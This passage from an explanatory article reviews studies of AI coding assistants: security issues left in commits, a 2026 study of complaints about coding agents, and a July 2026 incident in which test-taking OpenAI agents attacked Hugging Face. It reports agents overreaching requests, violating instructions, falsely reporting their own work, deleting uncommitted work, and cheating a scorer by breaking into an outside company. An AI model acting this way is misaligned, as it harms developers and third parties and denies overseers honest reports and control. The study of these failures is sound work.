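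About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues introduced, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables or overly broad error handling. The assistants removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

Liu and colleagues next searched for each issue in the project's latest version:

| Time since the commit | Issues still present |
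|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |
| All | 22.7% |

The older groups don't have clearly lower percentages, as they would if projects removed issues at a steady rate. One explanation is that developers deal with most issues early and leave the rest alone. In one project, for example, a maintainer removed an unused variable the next day in a commit that mentioned a linter error. But the groups also contain different projects and assistants, so the table doesn't follow one set of issues as it ages.

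An issue that disappears hasn't necessarily been fixed. Liu and colleagues count it as gone even if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file. They also collected commits from all branches, so some issues may have disappeared from the count because the project never merged the code.

In a manual check of 99 findings, 14% were false positives, and the automatic check for whether an issue remained was right 85% of the time. The analyzers also miss many real flaws, such as a missing ownership check, and the study can't show how long those persist. It also has no comparison with human code, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. The 22.7% therefore shows that many reported issues stay in projects, but not that issues from assistants stay longer than those from people.

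### Complaints in 20,574 developer sessions

Commits contain only the changes developers kept, whereas session logs also record unwanted actions that a developer had the agent undo. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories whose developers had made their logs public. They looked for episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns that become visible when a developer corrects or objects to something the agent did.

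The labelling had three stages, all using GPT-5.4:

1. The model read each session and extracted possible episodes, with quotations as evidence.
2. In a second pass, it discarded episodes that the quotations didn't support. This left 16,118 of 29,896.
3. It labelled each remaining episode by type, cause, damage and resolution.

Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. On a separate sample of 100, the model's labels for the type of problem matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time.

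Tang and colleagues classed 10.20% of the episodes as overreach, meaning the agent went beyond the request. Sometimes an agent changed code when the developer had only asked a question, or turned a narrow task into a larger redesign. Violations of an explicit instruction were more common (38.33%), as were false reports about the agent's own work (22.58%). An episode could have more than one label.

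The 10.20% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 1,640 episodes, so at most 8% of the sessions contained such an episode. The percentage also can't be compared directly with benchmark rates of boundary violations, which count every detected violation whether or not anyone objected. If an agent upgraded the image library and the developer never noticed, the session log would contain no episode.

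Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Overreach made up a smaller share of episodes over that period, while the shares of instruction violations and false reports grew. Better agents could explain the overall decline, but developers may also have changed what they asked for or how closely they watched the agents.

In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, for instance when an agent deleted uncommitted work. These counts are approximate because the model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time. Developers were also present to object in every episode, so the low rate of lasting damage may not apply to agents that work for hours without supervision.

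### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes some of the test problems as impossible. Around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat, looking for answers that the automated scorer would wrongly accept. OpenAI and two outside organizations published reports on the attack on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

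METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. In most of the earlier examples, side effects were unneeded additions to a task, such as an upgraded library. Here the agents' pursuit of a score led to the side effect, which harmed an outside company.

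Agents are more likely to cheat on impossible problems if the scorer gives no credit for reporting that a problem can't be solved, because cheating is then the only way to earn a score. Ma and colleagues' verifier training had a similar flaw, since an agent that only reported that a contract was impossible would have lost points. Developers would need to limit agents' access even with a better scorer.

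One incident can't show how often this happens, and agents taking hacking tests are more likely than most to respond to an obstacle by attacking something. The conclusion about motive is also less certain than the fact of the attack. METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to search the records, because there were too many for people to read in the time available. Mother Jones reports that the investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.
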